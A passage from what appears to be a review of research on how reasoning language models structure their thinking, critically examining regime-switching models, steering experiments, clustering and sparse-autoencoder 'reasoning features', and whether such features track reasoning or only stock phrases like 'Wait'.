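3. They calculated how favouring that regime would change the predicted next activation, and pushed the base model's activation in that direction.

Each steered model made eight attempts at every problem that its base model had failed in all eight attempts. Qwen-1.5B solved at least once 60% of these problems on GSM8K, 24% on MATH-500 and 22% on SVAMP. Llama-8B did so for 46% on GSM8K, 33% on MATH-500 and 28% on MMLU-Pro.

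They compare these figures with a base-model score of zero, but that score is zero only because they selected problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. If the base model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it will still fail all eight 43% of the time, and the problem will then enter the test set. In eight new attempts, the same model has a 57% chance of solving it at least once without steering. On MMLU-Pro, where questions typically have ten options, eight random guesses would also include the right answer 57% of the time, about twice the steered model's score. A fair comparison would give the unsteered model eight new attempts and would include random pushes of the same size.

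The intervention may also test only part of the reasoning dynamics. When persistence is around 0.8, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so most pushes would encourage the model to stay in it. If the gains hold up against a fair baseline, they might show that staying on one line of reasoning for longer helps, but not that the model needs to follow a particular sequence of regimes.

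Harrasse and colleagues also tested how well switching models transfer between base and reasoning models. Those fitted to base models lost an average of 25.1% of the original R² when applied to the traces of reasoning models, and the reverse transfer lost 17.4%. The researchers infer that reasoning training develops dynamics that the base model already has in part. However, the absolute loss was about 0.10 in both directions, and the percentages differ mainly because the original R² was lower for the reasoning models.

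### Dropping attempts that look likely to fail

The regimes may still be useful for choosing between attempts. Harrasse and colleagues estimated whether each regime was more common in traces that ended in correct or incorrect answers. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four attempts at a problem and stops them at a quarter of the token budget. It scores each attempt on several measures, including the likelihood of its transitions and the time spent in regimes associated with failure. It then finishes the highest-scoring attempt, generates some new ones, and chooses an answer by a fixed rule.

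PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several answers, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain, from 87.5% to 100% for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, comes from a set of only 21 problems, and the majority vote's score had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The other sets contain 18 to 50 problems, so the individual gains are uncertain, though their consistency is encouraging.

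The score combines the regimes with other measures, so how much the regimes contribute is unclear. Belkhiter and colleagues found that a simple token limit saved about as much as their 13 step types did, so a comparison with a simpler pruning rule would be useful here too. PrefixGuard also needs earlier traces labelled as correct or incorrect, so this use of the regimes is not fully unsupervised.

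### Rewards or imitation?

Harrasse and colleagues suggest that RL could produce persistent regimes because, unlike next-token prediction, it rewards a whole trace for reaching the right answer, which may favour sticking with a coherent strategy. They support this with a proof, but the proof assumes that continuing with the current strategy is usually worth more than switching, and persistence follows almost directly from that assumption. The proof doesn't address whether RL makes continuing more valuable.

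Comparing the four pairs does not test this explanation directly, because none of the reasoning models was trained with RL alone. Three are distilled, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The distilled models could have inherited persistence from a teacher trained with RL, or they may just write longer stretches of similar sentences, as their teacher does. Running a base model and its reasoning version over the same text would help separate changes in the model from changes in what it writes.

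A further experiment makes the RL explanation less convincing. Harrasse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, without RL, and fitted switching models at several points during training. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. Imitation alone can therefore increase the number of regimes. Persistence fell as training continued, but they think longer training or updating all the weights might reverse this. A better test of their RL explanation would compare a base model with a version trained only by RL, such as Qwen2.5-32B with ORZ-32B.

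## Are the clusters in the model, or made by the method?

Switching models can find hidden states in a system that has none, and clustering has the same weakness. K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has as many features as its designer chose, and a language model can name almost any set of sentences. A named group is therefore not evidence that anything in the reasoning model corresponds to it. Better evidence could come from how well the groups are separated, whether they reappear in a new run, whether people recognise them, and whether they change when the reasoning changes.

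### Two groups where there are none

Suppose that points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The data have no groups, but k-means with k = 2 cuts the line in half. For a point at position x in the left half, the average distances to its own half (a) and to the other half (b) are

a = x² + (0.5 − x)²

b = 0.75 − x

In the middle of the left half, at x = 0.25, a is 0.125 and b is 0.5, so the silhouette score is 0.75. At the cut, both distances are 0.25 and the score is 0. The average over all points is 2 − 1.25 ln 3, or about 0.63. Researchers often take a score above 0.5 as a sign of well-separated groups, so by that rule the two halves of this line count as well-separated groups.

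Silhouette scores also depend on the number of dimensions, so a higher threshold would not solve the problem. Distances between points tend to become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. A point's average distance to its own cluster then moves closer to its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and the score falls. A silhouette of 0.2 for activations could therefore be better evidence of groups than 0.63 for points on a line.

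### What would be a fair comparison?

A score becomes informative when we know what the same procedure would give on similar data without groups. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes two ways to make such data. The first scatters points evenly over the region the real data occupy. The second shuffles each coordinate of the real data separately among the points, so that (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) might become (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each coordinate keeps its values, but groups that depend on a combination of coordinates disappear.

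Scrambling also removes correlations, which can make the comparison unfair. If points lie evenly along the diagonal of a square, cutting the diagonal in half gives a score of 0.63 again. The scrambled points fill the whole square, and cutting that in half gives a score below 0.5. The diagonal scores higher than its scrambled version because it is long and thin, even though its points form no groups.

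Activations are likely to have this problem, since a small share of the possible directions usually accounts for most of their variation. A fairer comparison would draw points from a single multivariate normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the activations. It would also repeat the whole procedure on those points, including the choice of k, because picking the best of several values raises the score even when there are no groups. If the activations still scored higher, that would be good evidence that they don't come from a single normal distribution. They could still form a continuous curve rather than separate clusters.

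### Does another run find the same groups?

Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of their SAEs five times, changing only the random seed. The SAE has 15 features and describes sentences at layer 16 of ORZ-7B, an RL-trained model. For each of the ten pairs of runs, they paired the features one to one by cosine similarity and counted two features as matched if their similarity exceeded 0.7. On average, 93.3% of the features matched. The lowest rate was 80%, for one pair of runs, and three pairs had a rate of 100%.

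Venhoff and colleagues contrast this with the roughly 30% of features that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found to be shared in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. That figure comes from an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for an SAE with about 33,000 features on a much smaller model, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries generally share more features. Their rule is also stricter, since Venhoff and colleagues describe only one comparison. Paulo and Belrose count two features as shared only if they are partners by both encoder weights and decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.

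A small dictionary could be stable even if the data had no groups. On the evenly filled line, each round of k-means moves the cut halfway to the middle, so a cut that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.45. Every run ends with the same two halves, so the clusters are perfectly stable.

Von Luxburg reports a general version of this result. Given enough data, a version of k-means that always finds the best solution is perfectly stable if that solution is unique, even when k is wrong. Ordinary k-means can get stuck on a worse solution, and if the data have well-separated groups, it tends to become unstable when k is too large. Instability is therefore a useful warning that k may be wrong, but stability is much weaker evidence that k is right.

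The 93.3% shows that the 15 categories are not an accident of one run, which matters because Venhoff and colleagues build the rest of their analysis on such categories. But all five runs used the same sentences from one model. Training on separate sets of problems, or on different subjects, would be a harder test.

An unstable feature can still be meaningful. One SAE trained by Paulo and Belrose had a feature for abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. The closest feature in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something different. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. Even if a feature has a clear name, a second run may not find it, and the list it belongs to may be one of several possible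 lists.

### Do people see the same categories?

Venhoff and colleagues also had a person label the 15 ORZ-7B categories. The person read example sentences from each category and wrote a title and description without seeing the ones written by o4-mini, the language model that labelled the categories. The two sets of labels agreed fully for eight categories, partly for six, and not at all for one.

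In the partial matches, the person tended to name the subject matter, while o4-mini named a mental operation. For one group, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". In the one clear disagreement, the person labelled the group as logical and combinatorial statements, and o4-mini labelled it as stating intermediate results.

Venhoff and colleagues think that o4-mini captured the function better. But o4-mini's prompt asked for a cognitive function, so the person may have been right, and these groups may just contain sentences about physics or combinatorics. To test this, one could collect sentences that apply a known formula in another subject and see whether the SAE puts them in the same group.

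People also checked the LLM judge that scored the taxonomies for consistency, completeness and independence. Their agreement with the judge was between 0.45 and 0.52, measured by kappa or correlation depending on the score. For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.5 means agreement on 75% of cases, compared with 50% from guessing. On well-defined categories, agreement rose to a kappa of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.92, so the disagreement was mostly about vague categories. Since these scores guided the choice of how many categories to keep, the number of categories is uncertain too.

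### Directions that are almost parallel

The decoder directions in these SAEs are nearly parallel, but the categories can still be quite different. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, because they share a large first component. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

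Venhoff and colleagues could have subtracted the shared part in this way and measured the cosines again. They instead used ratings of written descriptions, which are only indirect evidence about the model's activations. When naming the categories, they also prompted o4-mini to state what each one excludes, which probably makes the descriptions more distinct. Even the two halves of the evenly filled line could be described as "small numbers" and "large numbers", which a judge would rate as very different.

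Nearly parallel directions could also weaken the stability test. If a second run found the same two directions, pairing (10, 1) with the wrong partner would still give a cosine of 0.98 and count as a match. Venhoff and colleagues do not say whether they matched features by encoder weights or decoder directions. The 0.7 threshold excluded some pairs, but we would need the cosines between features that are not partners to know how strict it was.

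### Grouping solutions by approach

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider set of tests to examine whether a model's activations group solutions by topic, such as geometry or algebra, or by approach, such as working through every case.

They studied eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the other five are ordinary instruction-tuned models. All of them attempted the same 3,800 problems from five sources, including GSM8K and MATH. The procedure has four steps:

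1. The model writes a solution, always choosing the most likely next token.
2. The program runs the problem and the finished solution through the model again, so that the text stays fixed during measurement.
3. For each component of the network, the program computes three numbers over the reasoning tokens: the average size of the activations, their root mean square, and an importance score. Together, these numbers form the solution's signature.
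4. The program compresses the signatures to 20 numbers and sorts them with k-means, choosing the k from 5 to 12 with the best silhouette score.

The importance score of a component is

importance = a × ‖∇L‖ / ‖θ‖,

where a is the average size of its activations, θ its weights, and L the model's average error in predicting the tokens of its own solution. The gradient ∇L measures how sensitive that error is to small changes in the weights. A component scores highly if it is both active and influential.

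Each signature describes a whole solution, so these groups are broader than reasoning behaviours. The invented trace about multiples of 2 and 3 would have a single signature, even though it changes its approach halfway.

Goudarzi and colleagues clustered each combination of model and source separately, which gave 225 clusters across 40 combinations. The silhouette scores were low, from 0.12 to 0.32 with an average of 0.20. For the MATH problems, the best k was 5 in all eight models, which is the smallest value they allowed. Two, three or four groups might have scored better, so the choice of k is poor evidence for five or more natural groups.

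### A test that almost anything passes

Goudarzi and colleagues first compared each set of clusters with 200 random partitions with the same group sizes. The clusters had a higher silhouette score than every random partition in all 40 combinations. They conclude that the clusters are real.

This test is weak because k-means produces compact groups, while a random partition scatters each group across the whole space. K-means should therefore score higher on almost any data. The evenly filled line would pass, since cutting it in half scores 0.63 and random halves score about 0. A fair comparison would run the same clustering on data without groups, instead of randomising the labels on the original data.

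### What do the clusters have in common?

The second test checked whether the clusters were meaningful. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest to each cluster's centre. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four of the five shared an approach the judge could name. The name had to be more specific than the topic label or cut across topics, and the judges had to reject vague names such as "algebraic manipulation".

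The judges found 82% and 77% of the clusters coherent. For comparison, they read 80 sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters of the same model and source. They found only 6% and 11% of these sets coherent, so they were not inventing an approach for every set they saw.

In one cluster from GSM8K, the solutions calculate several named quantities in turn and then combine them. A cluster from MATH contains problems in geometry, algebra, number theory and precalculus. Goudarzi and colleagues say that all five of its central solutions turn the conditions into equations, eliminate variables and solve what remains. This description applies to much of competition mathematics, and it hardly fits the fifth solution, which counts digits and then tests for divisibility.

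The five solutions from each cluster are close to one another in activation space, unlike the five controls. But neighbouring solutions would resemble each other even if they lay on a continuum with no distinct clusters. A better control would take a random solution and its four nearest neighbours, regardless of cluster borders. If those sets were just as coherent, the borders would mean little. The judges also read only five solutions from each cluster, while the average MATH cluster holds 240 of the 1,200 solutions.

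This test gives good evidence that solutions with similar signatures often share an approach. That is useful to know, but it could be true even if the solutions did not form separate groups.

### Topic in the text, approach in the activations?

Goudarzi and colleagues call a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its solutions share one topic label. They found that 36.9% of the activation clusters were topic-pure. This figure is, if anything, too high, because GSM8K has only one topic label, so all 43 of its clusters are automatically topic-pure. Without them, the figure is 22.0%.

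They then used the same procedure to cluster the text of the same solutions, representing each solution by its words and giving more weight to rare ones. Of these text clusters, 81.8% were topic-pure. The text clusters matched the topics more closely than the activation clusters did, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.38 compared with 0.10. This index is 0 when two groupings agree no better than chance and 1 when they are identical.

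The activation clusters therefore don't simply copy the vocabulary. But the broader conclusion, that models organise mathematics by approach and not by topic, depends on how Goudarzi and colleagues represented the text and the activations. Giving rare words more weight in the text favours topics, since words like "triangle" and "prime" distinguish one topic from another. The activation signatures disfavour topics because they record how large the activations are in each component but not their directions, so (5, 0) and (0, 5) look identical. If a model represents topics by directions, as SAE research generally assumes, the signatures would lose most of that information before clustering.

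### Changing the approach or only the wording

In the third test, Goudarzi and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt for each of 50 problems: the original, two paraphrases, and several versions requesting different valid approaches. The models solved all 280 prompts, and the program clustered the new signatures. If the clusters reflect the approach, requesting a different approach should move the solution to another cluster, but paraphrasing the problem should not.

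The two reported rates are not directly comparable. The paraphrase rate is the share of individual paraphrases that stay in the original's cluster. The shift rate is the share of problems whose approach prompts land in at least two clusters, so a problem with more prompts has more chances to count.

We can correct for this by calculating the highest possible shift rate if approach prompts had no more effect than paraphrases. With two prompts per problem, the shift rate would equal the share of paraphrases that move. With three, any problem that shifts has at least two differing pairs out of three, so the rate could be at most 1.5 times that share. The problems have 2.6 approach prompts on average, so the limit is 1.3 times the share.

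| Model | Paraphrases that stay | Highest shift rate if approach had no extra effect | Actual shift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 72% | 36% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84% | 21% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 78% | 29% | 60% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 82% | 23% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 68% | 96% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 31% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70% | 39% | 84% |
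| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72% | 36% | 78% |

The actual shift rate is well above the limit in all eight models. This includes Mistral-7B-Instruct, which Goudarzi and colleagues count as only a partial success because rewording the problem often moved its solutions.

This is much stronger evidence than the random partitions, because the problem stays the same and only the request changes. Cluster assignments would not change if the clusters were based on topic, and they would change about as often for a paraphrase as for a new approach if the clusters were arbitrary.

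The test still does not separate the approach from the wording of the solution. Paraphrasing the question probably leads to much the same solution, and the question itself is not part of the signature. Asking the model to list every case produces a different text, with more numbers and repetition, and the clusters could reflect those differences instead of the approach. One could rule this out by having the model write the same approach in two very different styles and checking that the cluster stays the same.

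### Where clustering finds little

Other attempts have been less successful. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to help solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability (SAT) problems. The model chooses one variable in a large formula, and a solver then works separately on the case where that variable is true and the case where it is false. The model explains each choice in a few sentences.

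Erata and colleagues took 2,000 of these explanations, represented them by their words and word pairs, and clustered them using k-means with 3 to 10 groups. The best silhouette score was 0.088, with 10 groups. The groups mostly followed recurring vocabulary, such as "high clause" or "positive" and "negative".

This failure is only weak evidence about activations, since the method used only text, and the prompt had asked for as few sentences as possible. It is stronger evidence about the categories, because a program is unlikely to find clean groups if experts can't agree on the main strategy. Two experts each chose the main strategy in the same 50 explanations from a list of known strategies, and their kappa was just 0.37. An LLM judge agreed slightly better with each expert (0.45 and 0.48) than the experts did with each other. Many explanations mentioned several strategies at once, such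 as choosing a variable because it is common and because it splits the formula evenly.

The second case does involve activations. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, as it moved through a small grid to reach a goal. They averaged each sentence's activations at a middle layer and clustered the averages for 25,000 sentences. One method they tried, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions separated by emptier space. Unlike k-means, it doesn't have to assign every point to a cluster, and it left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned.

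Okcu and colleagues instead used k-means with 12 groups for their main analysis, partly because it assigns every sentence to a group. They compared the groups with labels for what each sentence does, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information between the groups and the labels was 0.131, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (an exact match). They sensibly refer to the groups by number and do not treat them as kinds of reasoning.

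Neither figure is conclusive. Density is hard to estimate from 25,000 points in 100 dimensions, so HDBSCAN can miss groups that exist, and its results depend on its settings. The labels were also imperfect, since people agreed with only 32% of the labelling model's "checking" labels. Still, HDBSCAN is one of the few methods here that can leave a sentence ungrouped, and it did so for most sentences.

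### Separate kinds or regions of a continuum?

If behaviours were separate kinds, most steps would lie near the centre of a group and few would lie between groups. If they formed a continuum, many steps would lie at every point between two centres, and the borders would depend on the method. The groups could still be useful, just as "tall" and "short" tell us something about a person even though height is continuous.

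For most steps, the evidence so far fits a continuum better than distinct clusters. Silhouette scores are low, HDBSCAN leaves most sentences unassigned, and both people and LLM judges have trouble with borderline cases such as sentence 5 of the invented trace. There could still be a few distinct kinds within the continuum, perhaps among the 22.9% of sentences that HDBSCAN did assign. Statements of the final answer are a plausible candidate, because they fell mostly into one regime in each model that Harrasse and colleagues examined.

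A third possibility, which suits SAEs better, is that a step can combine several behaviours in different amounts. Venhoff and colleagues allow up to three features per sentence, so sentence 5 could be partly a check and partly a new plan. Low silhouette scores would then be no objection, because we wouldn't expect the sentences to form separate groups. We would still need to know whether the model uses these particular behaviours or whether a different set would describe its activations equally well. The seed test bears on this, but only for SAEs of the same size trained on the same sentences.

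A simple test of whether two groups, such as checking and calculating, are separate kinds would be to place every sentence on the line between their centres. A clear dip in the number of sentences near the middle would suggest two kinds. The evenly filled line would show no dip, despite its silhouette score of 0.63.

### Do the taxonomies agree with each other?

If the categories came from the model, different methods should find similar ones, but the results are mixed. The SAE taxonomies of distilled models have a category for verification, which has no operator in ReasonOps. Backtracking, at least in name, has an operator in ReasonOps but no category in the SAE taxonomies. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers used different models, problems and units of text.

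Comparisons on the same traces are more informative, and they also show limited agreement. Goudarzi and colleagues clustered the same solutions by text and by activations, and the two sets of clusters differ greatly in how closely they follow topics. Okcu and colleagues found that their activation clusters barely match labels based on what the same sentences do. A good next step would be to label one set of traces with ReasonOps, an SAE and a switching model, and measure how much the three sets of labels agree.

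It is equally uncertain whether different models share the same clusters. Goudarzi and colleagues found coherent clusters in models from several families, but they clustered each model separately and did not test whether one model's clusters correspond to another's.

Outside mathematics, the specific categories change with the task. The explanations in the SAT study are about how often a variable occurs or whether it appears in both positive and negative form, and gpt-oss-20b uses many sentences to read the grid. Neither has a close equivalent in a school mathematics problem. Broader functions, such as setting up the problem, working on it and stating a conclusion, recur across subjects, but almost any written solution would contain them.

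## Do the features track reasoning, or only words such as "Wait"?

Sentence 4 of the invented trace checks a result and opens with "Let me check". Many checks in real traces also open with a stock phrase, such as "Wait" or "Let me verify". A feature that is active on these sentences could represent checking or just the phrase. Either feature could form a stable group that people and language models would name "verification", so most of the tests in the previous section can't distinguish them. Even the prompts that requested a different approach also changed the wording.

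### Choosing features by vocabulary

The objection was first aimed at SAEs that read one token at a time. The clearest example is the work of Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, because they use words to choose their features. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and then looked for "reasoning features" in four steps:

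1. They compared how often each word occurs in DeepSeek-R1's traces and in reference solutions to the same problems.
2. From the words that are much more common in the traces, they removed those that are also common in books, and chose ten of the rest by hand.
3. They scored every feature by how active it is near those ten words.
4. They read the passages that activate the 200 highest-scoring features, and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

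The score of a feature is

score = p × H^0.7 − q,

where p is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and q is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 1 if the feature responds to all of them equally and 0 if it responds to only one. A feature that responds equally to two words has H = log 2 / log 10 = 0.30, so p is multiplied by 0.43.

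A feature that detects only "wait" therefore can't get a positive score, but one that detects hesitant words in general would score very well, whether or not the model is reconsidering anything. Galichin and colleagues assume these words mark moments of reasoning, which is the point in dispute.

One of their results does count against the idea that the features only detect words. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for directions that matched the 46 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found none using ordinary text, and matches for only 4% of the features after further training the SAE on reasoning traces, which are full of the ten words. When they further trained it on both the reasoning model and the traces, 51 to 60% of the features had a match. If the features only detected words, we might expect the base model to have them too.

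However, Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can rotate a direction without changing what it represents. Paulo and Belrose found that most features of a large SAE have no match in a second SAE trained on the same model and data. A missing match is therefore only weak evidence that the base model lacks the feature.

### Why an SAE might prefer the phrase

The most thorough version of the objection comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They begin with a theorem about why an SAE might learn the phrase instead of the reasoning. Suppose that an activation from a reasoning trace has two parts:

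h = av₁ + bg

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", with a fixed direction v₁ and strength a. The second part, bg, is everything else about the reasoning. It varies from trace to trace, so g is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to one another. The average squared length of g is 1, so the second part has an average energy (squared length) of b².

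Suppose also that the SAE has all k directions in its dictionary. It could then rebuild every activation perfectly if there were no sparsity penalty. In the best solution, a penalty of λ on the strengths moves each one towards zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. The same effect lowered a strength from 5 to 4.5 in the earlier SAE example.

The cue loses only λ/2. The varied part loses much more, because its energy is divided into many small strengths. The theorem states that its surviving energy is, on average, at most

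b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

For example, suppose a = b = 1, so both parts start with the same energy, and there are 100 varied directions and a penalty of λ = 0.4. Then u = 0.4 × 10 / 2 = 2. The strength of the cue falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its energy. The strengths in the varied part are typically around 0.1, and the SAE switches off any below 0.2. The limit is 0.798 × 0.135 / 2 = 0.054, so at most about 5% of the varied part's energy survives. The actual share is about 1%.

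Ma and colleagues prove a similar limit for Top-K SAEs, though it is looser when there are few directions. With 100 varied directions and three active features, up to 38% of the varied energy could remain.

In the theorem, the SAE keeps the cue because the cue always has the same direction, and loses the rest because the theorem assumes the rest has no fixed direction. If all checks shared a direction regardless of their wording, the SAE would keep that direction just as easily. The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that has no fixed direction, but it doesn't establish whether reasoning lacks one. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

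### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not become active just because other text contains phrases that are typical of reasoning.
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

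They tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Only one, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a reasoning model. For that model, they used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. To find candidate features, they compared each feature's highest activations on short excerpts from reasoning traces with those on short excerpts from general web text. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages measured in standard deviations, and kept the top 100 in each combination.

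They then found the tokens that activate each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding them with the words that usually come before them. They classified each candidate by the method that had the largest effect. A d of at least 0.8 counted as a large effect, and anything below 0.2 as no effect.

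The table shows four of the combinations. The mathematics traces come from a set of 1,000 difficult problems, and the general traces come from questions on many subjects.

| Model and traces | Large effect | Medium or small effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mathematics | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-12B (layer 22), mathematics | 23 | 22 | 55 |
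| Gemma-3-4B (layer 22), mathematics | 63 | 27 | 10 |

Across the combinations, 45 to 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted words. This is strong evidence that contrast with ordinary text is a poor way to find reasoning features. But that range includes small effects, and counting only large ones lowers it to 23 to 66% in the main experiments.

Even a large effect doesn't mean the words explain all of a feature's activity, because the classification measures only how far they raise activation above its level on ordinary text, without comparing the result to activation on real reasoning. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 on web text and 10 on reasoning traces. If inserted words raise the web-text average to 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, then d is 1 and the feature counts as token-driven, although its activation is still far below 10.

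### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidates did not respond to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these more closely. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the tokens and passages that activate a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. It then tried to prove that the feature does not track reasoning, by writing two kinds of text:

- A false positive contains no reasoning but activates the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
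- A false negative is a paraphrase of one of those passages that keeps the reasoning but activates the feature to less than 5% of that maximum.

If a feature peaks at 20, for example, a false positive has to exceed 10 and a false negative has to stay below 1. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature and could stop once it had three examples of each kind. It then classified the feature using all the evidence.

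None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini was highly confident that 236 of them were not genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of "We are given". These features had passed the first test because they respond to longer patterns of wording, which a few inserted tokens may not reproduce.

### How far does the result reach?

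The search is a demanding test, because a model given information about what activates a feature has up to ten rounds to make that feature fail. It would help to know how many features for simpler concepts, such as a city or a colour, pass the same test. If most of them also fail, the result is better evidence about SAE features in general than about reasoning.

The counterexamples also depend on where reasoning begins and ends. Someone who writes "I need to figure out which bus to take" is arguably starting to reason, so a feature for planning might be right to activate. Paraphrases raise a similar problem. Rewriting the invented trace as a neat solution would keep the final method's logic but could easily remove the failed first attempt, and a feature for checking should then not activate.

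The choice of candidates also limits the result. Mathematics traces differ from web text in subject and format as well as in reasoning, so some of the top 100 features may respond to mathematics rather than reasoning. The candidates were also chosen for reasoning in general, which may exclude features for one behaviour, such as verification, because these should be inactive during most of a trace.

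Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. A model could represent checking with a combination of features that each have other uses. For example, one feature might be active whenever the model returns to an earlier number, and another whenever it compares two values. Neither would pass the test alone, but a check might be the only kind of step that activates both.

None of the SAEs in this study resembles the small sentence-level dictionaries of Venhoff and colleagues. RISE is closer because it also looks for individual features in a fairly large dictionary, but it uses activations at line breaks and does not select features by contrast with web text. The lexical objection may still apply to both methods, but this study doesn't test them.

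### Do averages over longer text avoid the problem?

Averaging activations over a sentence should reduce the influence of a stock phrase. In a 20-token sentence that begins with "Let me check", for example, the phrase supplies only three of the activations. Averaging can't remove its influence entirely, because the phrase also affects the activations of the 17 tokens after it. Averaging helps least with the very short checks of distilled models, such as "That seems right", where the stock phrase is the whole sentence.

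The most relevant evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose backtracking feature still detected 66% of passages without the usual cues. Some details of the test strengthen this result, while others weaken it.

A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five relations, including backtracking, planning and causal explanation. Wang and colleagues used 400 passages per relation to select one feature for it, and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's detection threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would exceed it. They fixed the features and thresholds before the model rewrote the test passages in two ways. One version kept the relation but removed the cue words, and the other kept some cue words but removed the relation.

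The 66% is therefore far above chance, while the token-level SAEs' result, under 5%, is no higher than the false-alarm rate. The second kind of rewrite is less informative. It kept the words that had activated the token-level SAEs, so it tested whether those words would also wrongly activate the averaged SAE. The averaged SAE might depend on different words, which this version need not contain. Even in the first kind of rewrite, backtracking stories may share vocabulary about obstacles and second attempts.

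The test shows that features of longer text can detect a change of plan even when the word "wait" is absent. But Wang and colleagues needed labelled examples to find the right feature, and the result may not hold for a small dictionary learned from a reasoning model's sentences.

Using whole steps is not enough by itself, either, since the step-level features of Yang and colleagues have to contain the step's wording.

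### A direct test for sentence features

A direct test would vary the phrase and the check separately. Here are four versions of a sentence from the invented trace:

| | Contains a check | Contains no check |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | "Let me check this on 1 to 6: the method gives 5, but only 4 numbers qualify." | "Let me check the multiples of 3 next: 60 / 3 = 20." |
| No stock phrase | "On 1 to 6, the method gives 5, but only 4 numbers qualify." | "Next come the multiples of 3: 60 / 3 = 20." |

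Researchers would put each version into the trace, run the trace through the model, and measure the strength of the verification feature. Suppose the strengths are 9 and 7 in the top row, and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. Adding the phrase raises the strength by 6, and adding a check raises it by only 2, so this feature mostly represents the phrase. If the top row were 9 and 3 and the bottom row 7 and 1, the two effects would be reversed.

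The test would need many sentences, written in several styles, so that the rewrites don't introduce a new cue. It would also need checks that find no error, because the check in this example finds one, and "but only" could become the cue. The result would show how much of a category depends on wording, which is more useful than a pass or fail.

### Directions built from labelled examples

Supporters of reasoning features often reply that if steering a model with a direction makes it check more, the direction must have something to do with checking. Some of the best-known steering results use labelled examples instead of an SAE, so they also help show what unsupervised discovery adds.

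In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had the models solve 500 tasks in ten categories, from logic to creative problem solving, and used GPT-4o to label the parts of each trace. They then computed difference-of-means vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and recalling knowledge, comparing each behaviour with the average over all the data.

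To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding each vector just before the behaviour would change the model's next-token prediction. They also compared the vectors with the model's own vectors for individual tokens, and avoided early layers of the Llama model where the two were very similar. This is a sensible precaution against choosing a vector that represents a single word. But choosing the layer with the largest effect on the next token could still favour a vector that makes a word such as "Wait" more likely.

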